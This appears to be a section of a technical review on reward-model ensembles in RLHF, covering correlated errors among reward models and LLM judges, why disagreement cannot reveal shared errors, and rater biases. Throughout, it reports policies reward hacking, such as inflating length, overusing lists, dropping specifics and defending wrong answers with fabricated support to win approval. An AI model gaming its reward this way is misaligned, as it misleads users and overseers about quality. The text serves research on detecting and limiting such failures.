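The 2026 experiments did not compare most pairs of methods. Fu and Xue found that their merged model generally reached higher gold scores than either full ensembles or weight averaging, but they tested no method that estimates uncertainty from a single model. *From Curiosity to Caution* compared its penalty with other rules for choosing among n responses, including one based on the chi-squared divergence, but not with an ensemble or a last-layer margin.

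*HARVE* (2026) introduces a shared benchmark of reward hacking, which pairs good responses with ones altered to exploit reward models and measures how often a reward model scores the good one higher. Across eight open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, average accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, and the largest model did worse than several smaller ones. On one kind of alteration, called hedge stripping, one model preferred the good response only 21% of the time. All eight models return only a score, so the results do not show whether subtracting a margin for uncertainty would have reversed the wrong choices.

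## Do the members of an ensemble make the same mistakes?

A penalty for disagreement corrects an overestimate only if some members of the ensemble don't make it. When every member scores a bad response too high, their scores stay close together, so the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalized score are all too high. Only experiments can show how often this happens, and the first ones on language models were discouraging.

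### Disagreement as a guide to error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used the Reddit summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They started every reward model from the same pretrained language model, gave it a new random output layer and fine-tuned the whole network. They trained each ensemble member on its own random half of the comparisons.

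If disagreement among the members reveals gaps in knowledge, then labelling the comparisons they disagree on most should improve the reward model fastest. At each step, Gleave and Irving drew 16 unlabelled comparisons and revealed the human label for the one with the most disagreement. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection rules did no better.

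To find out why, they trained one reward model on all the data, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and used it to label a smaller set for the ensemble. They then compared the members' disagreement about each pair with the ensemble's actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and reached a maximum of 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error (0.36² ≈ 0.13).

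The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that summaries with a predicted 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. This calibration mostly reflects how often raters disagree. It doesn't identify which predictions are wrong for lack of training data.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members resembled one another because they all started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning on a small dataset works because it keeps each member close to that model, but this also keeps the members similar. They suggested pretraining several language models instead. Their experiments covered one task and measured error only on ordinary summaries. They did not test summaries from a policy optimised against the reward model, where disagreement between members might be more informative.

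### Separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suggestion in 2023, with models that are small by today's standards. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text that the model read. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

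Two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant, were the same as in the earlier results. The third was summarizing news, for which the reward model learned from labelled examples of logical inference to judge whether a source text supports a summary. Each ensemble had five reward models, which shared the same pretraining in a "fine-tuning ensemble" and had different pretraining in a "pretraining ensemble".

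Two 3-billion-parameter models with the same pretraining picked the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases, the figure given earlier. Models with different pretraining did so in 40% of cases.

When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88. The average rose to 2.63 (89% of that gain) when scored by reward models with the same pretraining, and to 2.35 (76%) when scored by models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining therefore repeated part of the selecting model's overestimate. The gap between the two groups was about as wide with the smallest models, so using larger models did not remove it. Even the 76% may include errors that all 25 models shared.

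A larger reward model, with 11 billion parameters, then compared the chosen responses with those of the starting policy. These are the resulting win rates for best-of-n with 3-billion-parameter reward models, using the mean score for the ensembles.

| Reward model | Reddit summaries, n = 64 | Helpful assistant, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
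| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

This evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the models it evaluated, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model not trained on those comparisons, to choose between responses. Its choices confirmed the advantage of separate pretraining on the summarization task, but showed no significant difference between the two types of ensemble on the assistant task. They also showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the first evaluator's judgments had.

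Separate pretraining mattered more in reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, lowering the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the evaluator's score from 1.50 to 0.04 for the fine-tuning ensemble, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 for the pretraining ensemble. Subtracting the standard deviation did not help, since the score then fell from 1.70 to 0.64. With the two larger reward model sizes, weakening the KL penalty never lowered the evaluator's score for a pretraining ensemble.

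The results in *RewardUQ* point the same way, since a reward model's size and initialization had the greatest effect on its accuracy and calibration.

### Reward hacks that every ensemble missed

Good scores from an evaluator do not rule out reward hacking, so Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how training changed the text of the responses. They trained policies on the mean score of a pretraining ensemble with 770 million parameters per member, and on each member separately.

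On the assistant task, only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. After training, about half of the responses were lists for the ensemble policy and for three of the five policies trained on single members.

The Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, but the policy went far beyond anything in the data. The news summaries instead became shorter and lost most of their specific content, including numbers, because a summary that states less contains fewer claims that the reward model could score as unsupported. Ensembles of either type helped little on the news task, since every member rewarded the same simple strategy.

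The evidence on lists is weaker than the rest. Only three of the five single-model policies used lists at least as often as the ensemble policy. The ensembles measured also used the mean score, and a stricter rule such as the minimum might have discouraged lists. The evidence on length and omitted numbers is stronger because all the members rewarded them.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain these failures by how neural networks extrapolate. An ensemble's members tend to disagree on close cases, where a small change in the fit changes the prediction. Far from the training data, they can all extend the same trend and make the same mistake. Suppose that raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and that five reward models learned to add 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 per extra word. For a summary 60 words longer than usual, the mean bonus is 1.20 and the standard deviation is only 0.08.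 The mean minus the standard deviation is 1.12, and the minimum is 1.08. The disagreement grows with length, but the score grows much faster, so these cautious rules also reward the longest summary. If readers stop wanting extra words after the first ten, all five models are wrong by about the same amount.

The same weakness may affect other uncertainty estimates that do not measure distance from the data. Eisenstein and colleagues mention Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its output varies.

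### Why the synthetic experiments looked better

Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n selection, and also in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. The members of these ensembles differed only in fine-tuning, which should have made them less diverse than the ensembles whose members differed in pretraining, but the setting was easier in other ways.

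A gold reward model produced the labels and also scored the final responses. If it overvalued long answers, a policy that wrote long answers would have received a high gold score, and the experiment would have counted this as success. With human comparisons, the same habit shows up as a difference between the policy's responses and the ones people preferred. Another neural network can also imitate the function that produced the gold labels, whereas human choices depend on things that small reward models may all fail to represent.

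The two groups also measured the effect of the KL penalty differently. Coste and colleagues recorded score and divergence during training, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence, which gave the policies more time to learn responses that exploit the reward model.

### Biases common to many reward models

Later work found similar biases in reward models trained by different groups. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings of overconfidence, sycophancy (agreement with the user's opinions), sensitivity to the order of the answers, and a preference for redundant whitespace or invented supporting details. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that overconfidence and sycophancy persist in the best current reward models. It also reports that reward models favour the writing style of particular language models.

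Shared preference data are a likely cause of the last bias. Many of the responses in the public datasets come from a few families of language models, so a reward model trained on any of those datasets can learn to favour the phrasing of those language models. Five reward models from different developers would then have the same bias, even if they shared no weights or architecture.

It is hard to remove a known bias from every member without causing other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which Bu and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to make rewards depend less on length. Both worked, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people wanted the longer answer. A policy that can no longer gain from length may also exploit another bias, most likely sycophancy or expressed confidence, according to *Reward Bias Substitution*.

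Reward models share some weaknesses but not others. *HARVE* introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark that covers 13 types of altered response. On one type that relies on fake or unsupported authority, the accuracies of the eight reward models ranged from 34% to 98%. An ensemble of these models would disagree about such responses, and a cautious rule could reject many of them. On the hard chat comparisons from RM-Bench, another benchmark, however, seven of the eight models chose the better response less than a third of the time. The eight accuracies add up to 2.36, so on average between five and six of the eight models preferred the worse response. Averaging or voting cannot correct errors this widespread.

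### Do models from different developers err independently?

Researchers have rarely measured how much the errors of reward models from different developers overlap, but they have measured this overlap for general language models, which many developers now use as judges to label comparisons or score responses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both get it wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, the two models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Across 71 models on another, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

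They then estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement. On the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures agreed on 40% of their joint errors. Sharing a company added 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 8. Using models that differ in both would therefore remove only about a third of the agreement above chance. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13 or 14 points more often.

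*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found the same trend with a different measure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) calculated

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. The measure also takes into account the probability that each model gives to each answer. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and the more accurate groups had more similar errors. The trend was steeper for models fine-tuned to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data.

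Goel and colleagues also compared a model built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, with transformers of similar size and accuracy. They concluded that a new architecture may not be enough to make models differ, but their results are more encouraging than that. The similarity was 0.16 to 0.17 between instruction-tuned transformers from different developers, but about 0.06 between the Mamba model and those same transformers. They tested only one Mamba model of each type, though, so the lower similarity could be peculiar to that model.

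### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error varies as much as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab apply the same formula to the mean score of a reward model ensemble. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges of the same kind soon achieves very little.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Ten human labels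 were equivalent to 5.8 independent ones on the same task.

The result was similar when the judges chose the better of two responses, a task closer to what a reward model does. On 1,000 pairs of responses, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Kohli also asked the judges to reason step by step before answering, though only on the sentence pairs, and this made their errors slightly more alike.

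The errors of more recent models overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Five much weaker open models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20, so together they were equivalent to 2.8 independent judges.

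Some of this overlap may come from wrong reference labels. When a label is wrong, the judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong, which counts as a shared error. Suppose three judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of pairs, and 3% of the labels are wrong. The judges would then appear to be right about 92% of the time, with an error correlation of about 0.33. The more accurate the judges are, the larger the share of their recorded errors that comes from wrong labels. This could also explain part of the trend towards more similar errors in the two 2025 studies, because accurate models would agree on the right answer to a question with a wrong answer key.

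A related problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defined error as the forecast probability minus the actual outcome, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. But an outcome that nobody could have foreseen produces a similar error in all three forecasts, even if the models produced them independently.

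### How much does variety help?

The table shows how much overlap remained when models came from different sources. In the first row, overlap is the share of joint errors on which two models gave the same wrong answer, which would be 13% by chance alone. In the other rows, it is the error correlation, which would be zero if the errors were independent.

| Study | What differs | Overlap if the same | Overlap if different |
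|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Company and architecture | 54% | 40% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | Model family | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026), labels for online shopping | Model family | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues, pairs of responses | Developer, among the strongest models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Choosing models from different developers reduced the overlap in three of the four studies, but most of it remained. The largest reduction was in *SynthAVE*, which combined 21 judges, many of them the same model with a different prompt. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, although the panel was still more accurate than any single judge in it.

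Changing only the training seed helps even less. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned two judges from the same open model with different seeds. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to a panel was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge. Most reward model ensembles have consisted of models that differ about as little as these two judges.

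Training the members on different comparisons may not be enough either. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, then optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. The second model's scores rose less than the first's as the policy moved away from its starting point, so the two did not share all their errors. But both reward models came from models with the same pretraining data, and Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the gap therefore understates the amount of reward hacking.

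Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation between errors the most. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between the strongest models and the small open ones. Adding five small judges to six strong ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. However, the judges voted on fixed pairs of responses, while a policy in training would gradually shift toward responses that strong and weak models both overrate.

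## Can disagreement reveal an error that every model shares?

The researchers in the previous section could measure shared errors because they had human labels or a separate evaluator, but during policy training only the ensemble's scores are available. Afrin and Shihab worked out how much those scores can reveal about shared errors.

### What averaging removes and what disagreement measures

Suppose J reward models score the responses to one prompt on a common scale. The score of response a from model j is

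r_j(a) = q(a) + c(a) + u_j(a),

where q is the true quality, c is the shared error and u_j is the individual error of model j. Assume that these errors average zero over the responses and are independent of one another, and that every model's total error, c + u_j, has variance σ². The correlation between two models' total errors is then ρ = Var(c)/σ², the shared fraction of the variance.

The mean of the J scores has an error ē. Its variance combines J variances and J(J − 1) covariances:

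Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Disagreement, D, is the variance of the J scores around their mean. True quality is the same in every score, so it cancels. What remains is the mean of the squared errors minus the square of their mean, which on average is

E[D] = σ² − Var(ē) = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

Writing both results in terms of the two kinds of error makes the difference clear:

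Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

E[D] = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement measures only the models' individual errors, and averaging reduces only those errors. For example, two ensembles of five models, both with an individual error variance of 0.5, have the same expected disagreement of 0.4. If the first has no shared error, the variance of its average error is 0.1. If the second has a shared error variance of 0.5, the variance of its average error is 0.6, six times as large.

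Higher disagreement can even accompany a more accurate average. With σ = 1, five independent models have an expected disagreement of 0.8, and their average error has variance 0.2. At ρ = 0.5, the expected disagreement falls to 0.4 and the variance of the average error rises to 0.6.

Dividing σ² by Var(ē) gives the effective ensemble size, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), the same formula used for panels of judges in the previous section. Five models with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones. As J grows, the effective size approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it cannot exceed two.

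### What a growing ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove in two steps that the policy trained on an ensemble's mean score converges at a rate of 1/√J, which may seem to conflict with this limit.

The first step treats the J reward models as independent draws from all the models that the training procedure could produce. Let r̄ be the average of all those models. The differences between the drawn models and r̄ are independent and have mean zero, so the mean squared distance between the ensemble's mean score and r̄ is s²/J, where s² is the variance between training runs.

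The second step shows that similar rewards lead to similarly good policies. If two rewards lie between −B and B and differ by a root-mean-square distance Δ on the reference policy's responses, the true rewards of the resulting policies differ by at most

(exp(2B/β) / β) · SD(q) · Δ,

where β is the weight of the KL penalty and SD(q) is the standard deviation of true quality. Setting Δ to s/√J gives the rate.

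The policy therefore converges to the one trained on r̄, which is the best policy only if r̄ = q, meaning that the errors on each response average zero across training runs. Shared errors violate this assumption but not the others. Training runs that differ only in their random seeds can still be independent draws, but they all include the shared error c = r̄ − q, so their errors are correlated across responses. As the ensemble grows, its reward estimate still converges at the usual rate, but to r̄ instead of q.

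The two results also suggest why separate pretraining helped in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. Reward models built on the same pretrained model share the errors that come from it. If each reward model is pretrained separately, such an error affects only one of them, and averaging reduces it.

Some biases come from which answers raters are asked to compare. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a dataset in which raters compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding a constant to the score of every helpful answer leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so no amount of such data can determine how the two groups compare. If every training run ranks the two groups in the same way, the ensemble can agree on a wrong ranking.

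Even without bias, the guarantee is weak when the KL penalty is small. With B = 1, the factor exp(2B/β)/β is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 5 billion at β = 0.1.

### How much best-of-n can exploit

The variance describes a typical response, but optimisation searches for unusual ones. Afrin and Shihab therefore study best-of-n selection, which chooses the response with the highest mean score across the ensemble from K responses. They bound the overstatement, the amount by which the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality.

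Let z_k be the average error on response k, and assume that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any t > 0, the expected largest error is at most

(1/t) · log(Σ_k E[exp(t·z_k)]) ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), which gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K).

A similar argument bounds the loss in true quality. The chosen response has the highest score, so it can be worse than the best of the K responses by at most the difference between their errors. The expected loss is therefore at most 2√(2v log K).

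The table gives values for σ = 1 and K = 64. The last column is the actual expected overstatement if errors and true quality are independent and normal, and true quality also has variance 1.

| Ensemble | Variance of average error | Expected disagreement | Bound on overstatement | Actual overstatement, normal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 0 | 2.88 | 1.66 |
| Five independent models | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.29 | 0.43 |
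| Five models, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.23 | 1.11 |
| Infinitely many models, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.04 | 0.96 |

At ρ = 0.5, going from five models to infinitely many lowers the bound by only 9%, and raising K from 64 to about 147 cancels that reduction.

The bound grows slowly with K, but it assumes that the errors have light tails and keep the same distribution throughout the search. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that depend on earlier scores, provided that the errors still average zero and have equally light tails given the search history. Policy training can violate this condition because it moves the policy towards responses that the models score too highly.

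### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose someone proposes a function h(a), with an average of zero over the responses, and claims that the true quality is really q + h. To explain the same scores, every model's error must then be smaller by h:

(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j = r_j,

where e_j is the total error of model j. Every score is unchanged, and so is everything that anyone could compute from the scores, including their disagreement. Yet the shared error has changed by h, which can be any function with an average of zero. The scores therefore can't determine the shared error, however many models there are.

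Suppose five models all give response X a score of 2 and response Y a score of 3. The scores may be exactly right, or every model may underrate X by 1 and overrate Y by 1, so that X has a true quality of 3 and Y a true quality of 2. Picking X loses 1 point of quality if the scores are right, and picking Y loses 1 point if they are wrong in this way. Even a rule that chooses at random loses at least 0.5 points on average in one of the two cases.

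The earlier example of summary length has the same ambiguity. Five reward models gave a summary with 60 extra words a bonus of about 1.20. That bonus is correct if readers value the extra words and a shared error if they don't, and the scores are the same either way.

An error h that all the models share raises their mean, median and minimum scores by h but leaves the variance and standard deviation unchanged. In any ensemble method, a larger penalty on disagreement therefore protects more against errors that differ between models but does not reduce the shared error.

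A penalty can still help if shared and individual errors occur on the same responses. In the length example, the models' disagreement grew with length, so subtracting about 14 standard deviations would have cancelled the bonus. The same penalty would also cancel a bonus that readers agreed with, and we can't distinguish the two cases from the scores.

The result applies only to rules that use the scores alone. The margin in the linear theory also depends on which responses raters compared, so it can lower the score of a response that every model overrates if the features capture how that response differs from the data.

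More sophisticated ways of combining votes have a similar problem. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which uses the pattern of agreement between judges to estimate each judge's error rates without labels. The method assumes that judges err independently given the true answer. On the sentence pairs described earlier, it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires labels, reached only 72.2%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

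### Why one stronger judge is not enough

Outside evidence can resolve the ambiguity. A stronger judge's scores can stand in for true quality, but the judge also makes errors. Its score is q + η, where η is independent of the ensemble's errors and has variance τ². Subtracting this score from each model's score gives an apparent error of e_j − η. Because the same η appears in every apparent error, it is indistinguishable from a shared error and adds τ² to the apparent variance of the average.

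If five models have independent errors with standard deviation σ = 1 and also share an error with variance τ² = 0.5, the variance of their average error appears to be 0.7, compared with 0.2 without the shared error. Their errors appear to have a correlation of 0.33, which makes the five models equivalent to only 2.1 independent ones. The shared error doesn't change how much the models disagree, so disagreement cannot reveal it.

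Wrong reference labels also raise the measured correlation between judges' errors, though the increase can be small. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the labels for ten weak judges, the average error correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226, because these judges already made many errors of their own.

A stronger judge that shares the ensemble's errors causes the opposite problem. If its error also contains c, the subtraction removes c and makes the ensemble look much safer than it is. For five models with ρ = 0.5, the variance of the average error could appear to be as low as 0.1 instead of 0.6.

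### How two independent measures remove the noise

Afrin and Shihab's solution is to use two outside measures of quality, with errors η₁ and η₂. Instead of squaring one apparent error, it multiplies the two:

E[(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂)] = Var(ē).

The other terms vanish if η₁ and η₂ have mean zero and are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors. In a simulation with four models and a true variance of 0.625, a single measure with τ² = 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two measures gave 0.623.

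The method depends on that independence because any error common to both outside measures stays in the estimate. If both share the ensemble's error, that error again goes undetected. Two reward models, even from different developers, are therefore a poor choice. Afrin and Shihab suggest measures that work in different ways, such as a program that checks the final answer and a separate judge.

They also used pairs of responses to the same prompt to turn the estimate into a guarantee for a bounded score. They tested it on the GSM8K mathematics problems, using both an exact check of the answer and a reward model as measures. The typical estimated variance was 0.017, but with only 80 pairs the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of models, rules and search sizes, the resulting limits were no tighter than the range of the scores. Useful limits would have required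 about 100,000 pairs.

### What the tests on real models found

In one test, Afrin and Shihab compared a single reward model with an ensemble of four from three model families, using a separate reward model to measure quality. The four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, although noise in the separate model may have made this figure too low. With K = 32, the ensemble reduced the scores' overstatement of quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for responses from one small language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The choice of responses improved only a little, with the loss relative to the best available response falling from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

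Another test used GSM8K and judged answers only by whether they were correct, so the quality measure had no such noise. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The table shows how often each rule picked a correct answer.

| Rule | Problems with a correct choice, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
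| Mean of five | 12 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 13 |

None of these rules differed reliably from the mean. The cautious rules got one more problem right, and all of them still failed on about 30 solvable problems. The language model was right only about 3% of the time, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between the rules.

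Reliable outside measures are hardest to find for tasks that have no exact check. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from outside the ensemble, each from a different family. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one model tended to prefer responses that the other ranked low. At least one must be a poor measure of quality on those prompts, and there is no way to tell which without human ratings.

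Disagreement was also a weak guide to which data to collect. In a small experiment with three training runs, choosing prompts with high disagreement gave a final policy score 0.023 higher than choosing them at random, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069.

### Assumptions and contradictions as evidence

An assumption about the errors can take the place of an outside measure. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) treat judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and other shared influences, such as a preference for long answers. Their method finds the main patterns of shared variation in the scores and, in its simplest version, takes the strongest one as quality. This reduced error by up to 26.8% on public benchmarks. But if a shared preference for length influenced the scores more than quality did, the method would mistake length for quality. *CARE* suggests using a small set of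 human ratings when the assumption is in doubt. In the GSM8K test above, the method picked a correct answer for 11 problems, one fewer than the plain mean.

Logic can also prove that some errors exist. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) derives what the counts of agreements and disagreements between judges imply about their accuracy. Two judges can give each grade equally often and still never agree on an item. If there are only two possible grades, exactly one of them is wrong on each item, so their accuracies add up to 100% and they can't both be good. If the judges always agree, the counts don't prove that either has made an error.

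Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how to prove that some agreements between models are wrong without knowing the correct answers. They give two models a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The contradictions then prove that the models share at least 6 errors. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their answers are consistent, and the method can't distinguish them from correct ones.

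In tests with 15 open models, this check detected between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, after a correction for their tendency to answer yes. A comparable check for reward models would use pairs of responses whose correct ranking is known, such as a good response and a deliberately damaged copy of it.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to detect shared errors from the models' internal activations, which contain information missing from the answers. They trained a detector on labelled examples and measured how often it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement, where guessing would give 50%. It did so 82% of the time on the kinds of claims it was trained on, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets. A detector that used one model's activations did as well as one that used both.

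## What if the human comparisons are themselves misleading?

Human ratings can expose an error that every reward model shares only if the raters don't make the same error. Every guarantee for a reward learned from comparisons assumes that the true reward is among the candidate functions and that raters' choices follow the stated formula, usually Bradley–Terry, applied to that reward. If raters also respond to something else, such as a confident tone, the formula can still fit their choices perfectly with the wrong reward.

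### How more data can make the choice worse

Suppose a prompt has two answers, a correct one that expresses some doubt and a wrong one written with complete confidence. Raters who judged only quality would prefer the wrong answer 40% of the time, so its true advantage is log(40/60) = −0.405. The confident tone adds 0.81, so raters actually prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time. The table uses the correct answer as the baseline and a one-sided 95% bound, as before.

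| Comparisons | Estimated advantage of the wrong answer | Lower bound | Greedy policy picks it | Pessimistic policy picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.405 | −0.35 | 76% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.405 | 0.07 | 97% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.405 | 0.30 | over 99% | over 99% |

The estimates and bounds are for data in which exactly 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer. The last two columns allow for chance variation in the votes.

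After 20 comparisons, the typical lower bound is negative and the pessimistic policy keeps the correct answer. After about 70, the bound becomes positive and the policy switches to the wrong answer. The bound approaches 0.405 as the data grow, which reinforces the error. The margin measures how much the estimate would vary if similar raters repeated the comparisons, not whether their choices track quality.

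For a general version, let b be the raters' bias in favour of each response and B(π) its average under policy π. The fitted reward converges to r + b, if that sum is among the candidates. The earlier argument then limits the loss measured in r + b, and converting back to the true reward gives

loss ≤ 2 · (margin of the best policy) + B(π̂) − B(π*),

where π̂ is the pessimistic choice and π* the best policy. More data shrink only the first term. The bias cancels if it favours both policies equally, so a preference for length does no harm among answers of equal length.

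Training amplifies an unequal bias. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part, and shows that the spurious part can dominate as optimisation becomes more aggressive. For example, under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, a bias of 0.81 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 3,300.

### When no single reward fits the choices

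Raters' choices may also fit no single reward function, for example because different qualities decide different comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the fitted model then converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the raters' choice probabilities, as measured by KL divergence averaged over the pairs that raters compare. The fitted model therefore depends on which pairs they compare.

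Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, but are evenly split between A and C. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted reward puts A 0.81 above C and predicts that A would win 69% of the time. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted reward puts A only 0.27 above C. With enough data, the confidence interval becomes very narrow in both cases, but around different values.

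Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect on synthetic data. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 0.028 when the data followed a Bradley–Terry model and 0.066 when they did not. The fitted scores approached the same target in both cases, so the remaining error came mostly from the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers warn that the model may fit poorly when developers create the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

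*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) offers some protection against a wrong preference model, because its method converges to the right result if either the preference model or the reference policy is correctly specified. But the result is still based on what raters prefer, so their bias towards confidence remains.

### What raters respond to in practice

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters in the datasets it examined were biased against hedged answers but did not prefer emphatic expressions of certainty. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In more recent tests, *One Bias After Another* found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

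Human comparisons can also be biased toward responses that agree with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that a response's match with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference. It also cites evidence that trained models learn to defend wrong answers with fabricated or selective support, which raises human approval but barely changes correctness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the direction of the raters' bias determines whether training makes a model agree with users more or less. It conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

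Careful data collection may not remove these effects. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, attributes many of them to ordinary human judgement rather than labelling mistakes.

Raters also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 17% of ratings for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request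 worded differently.

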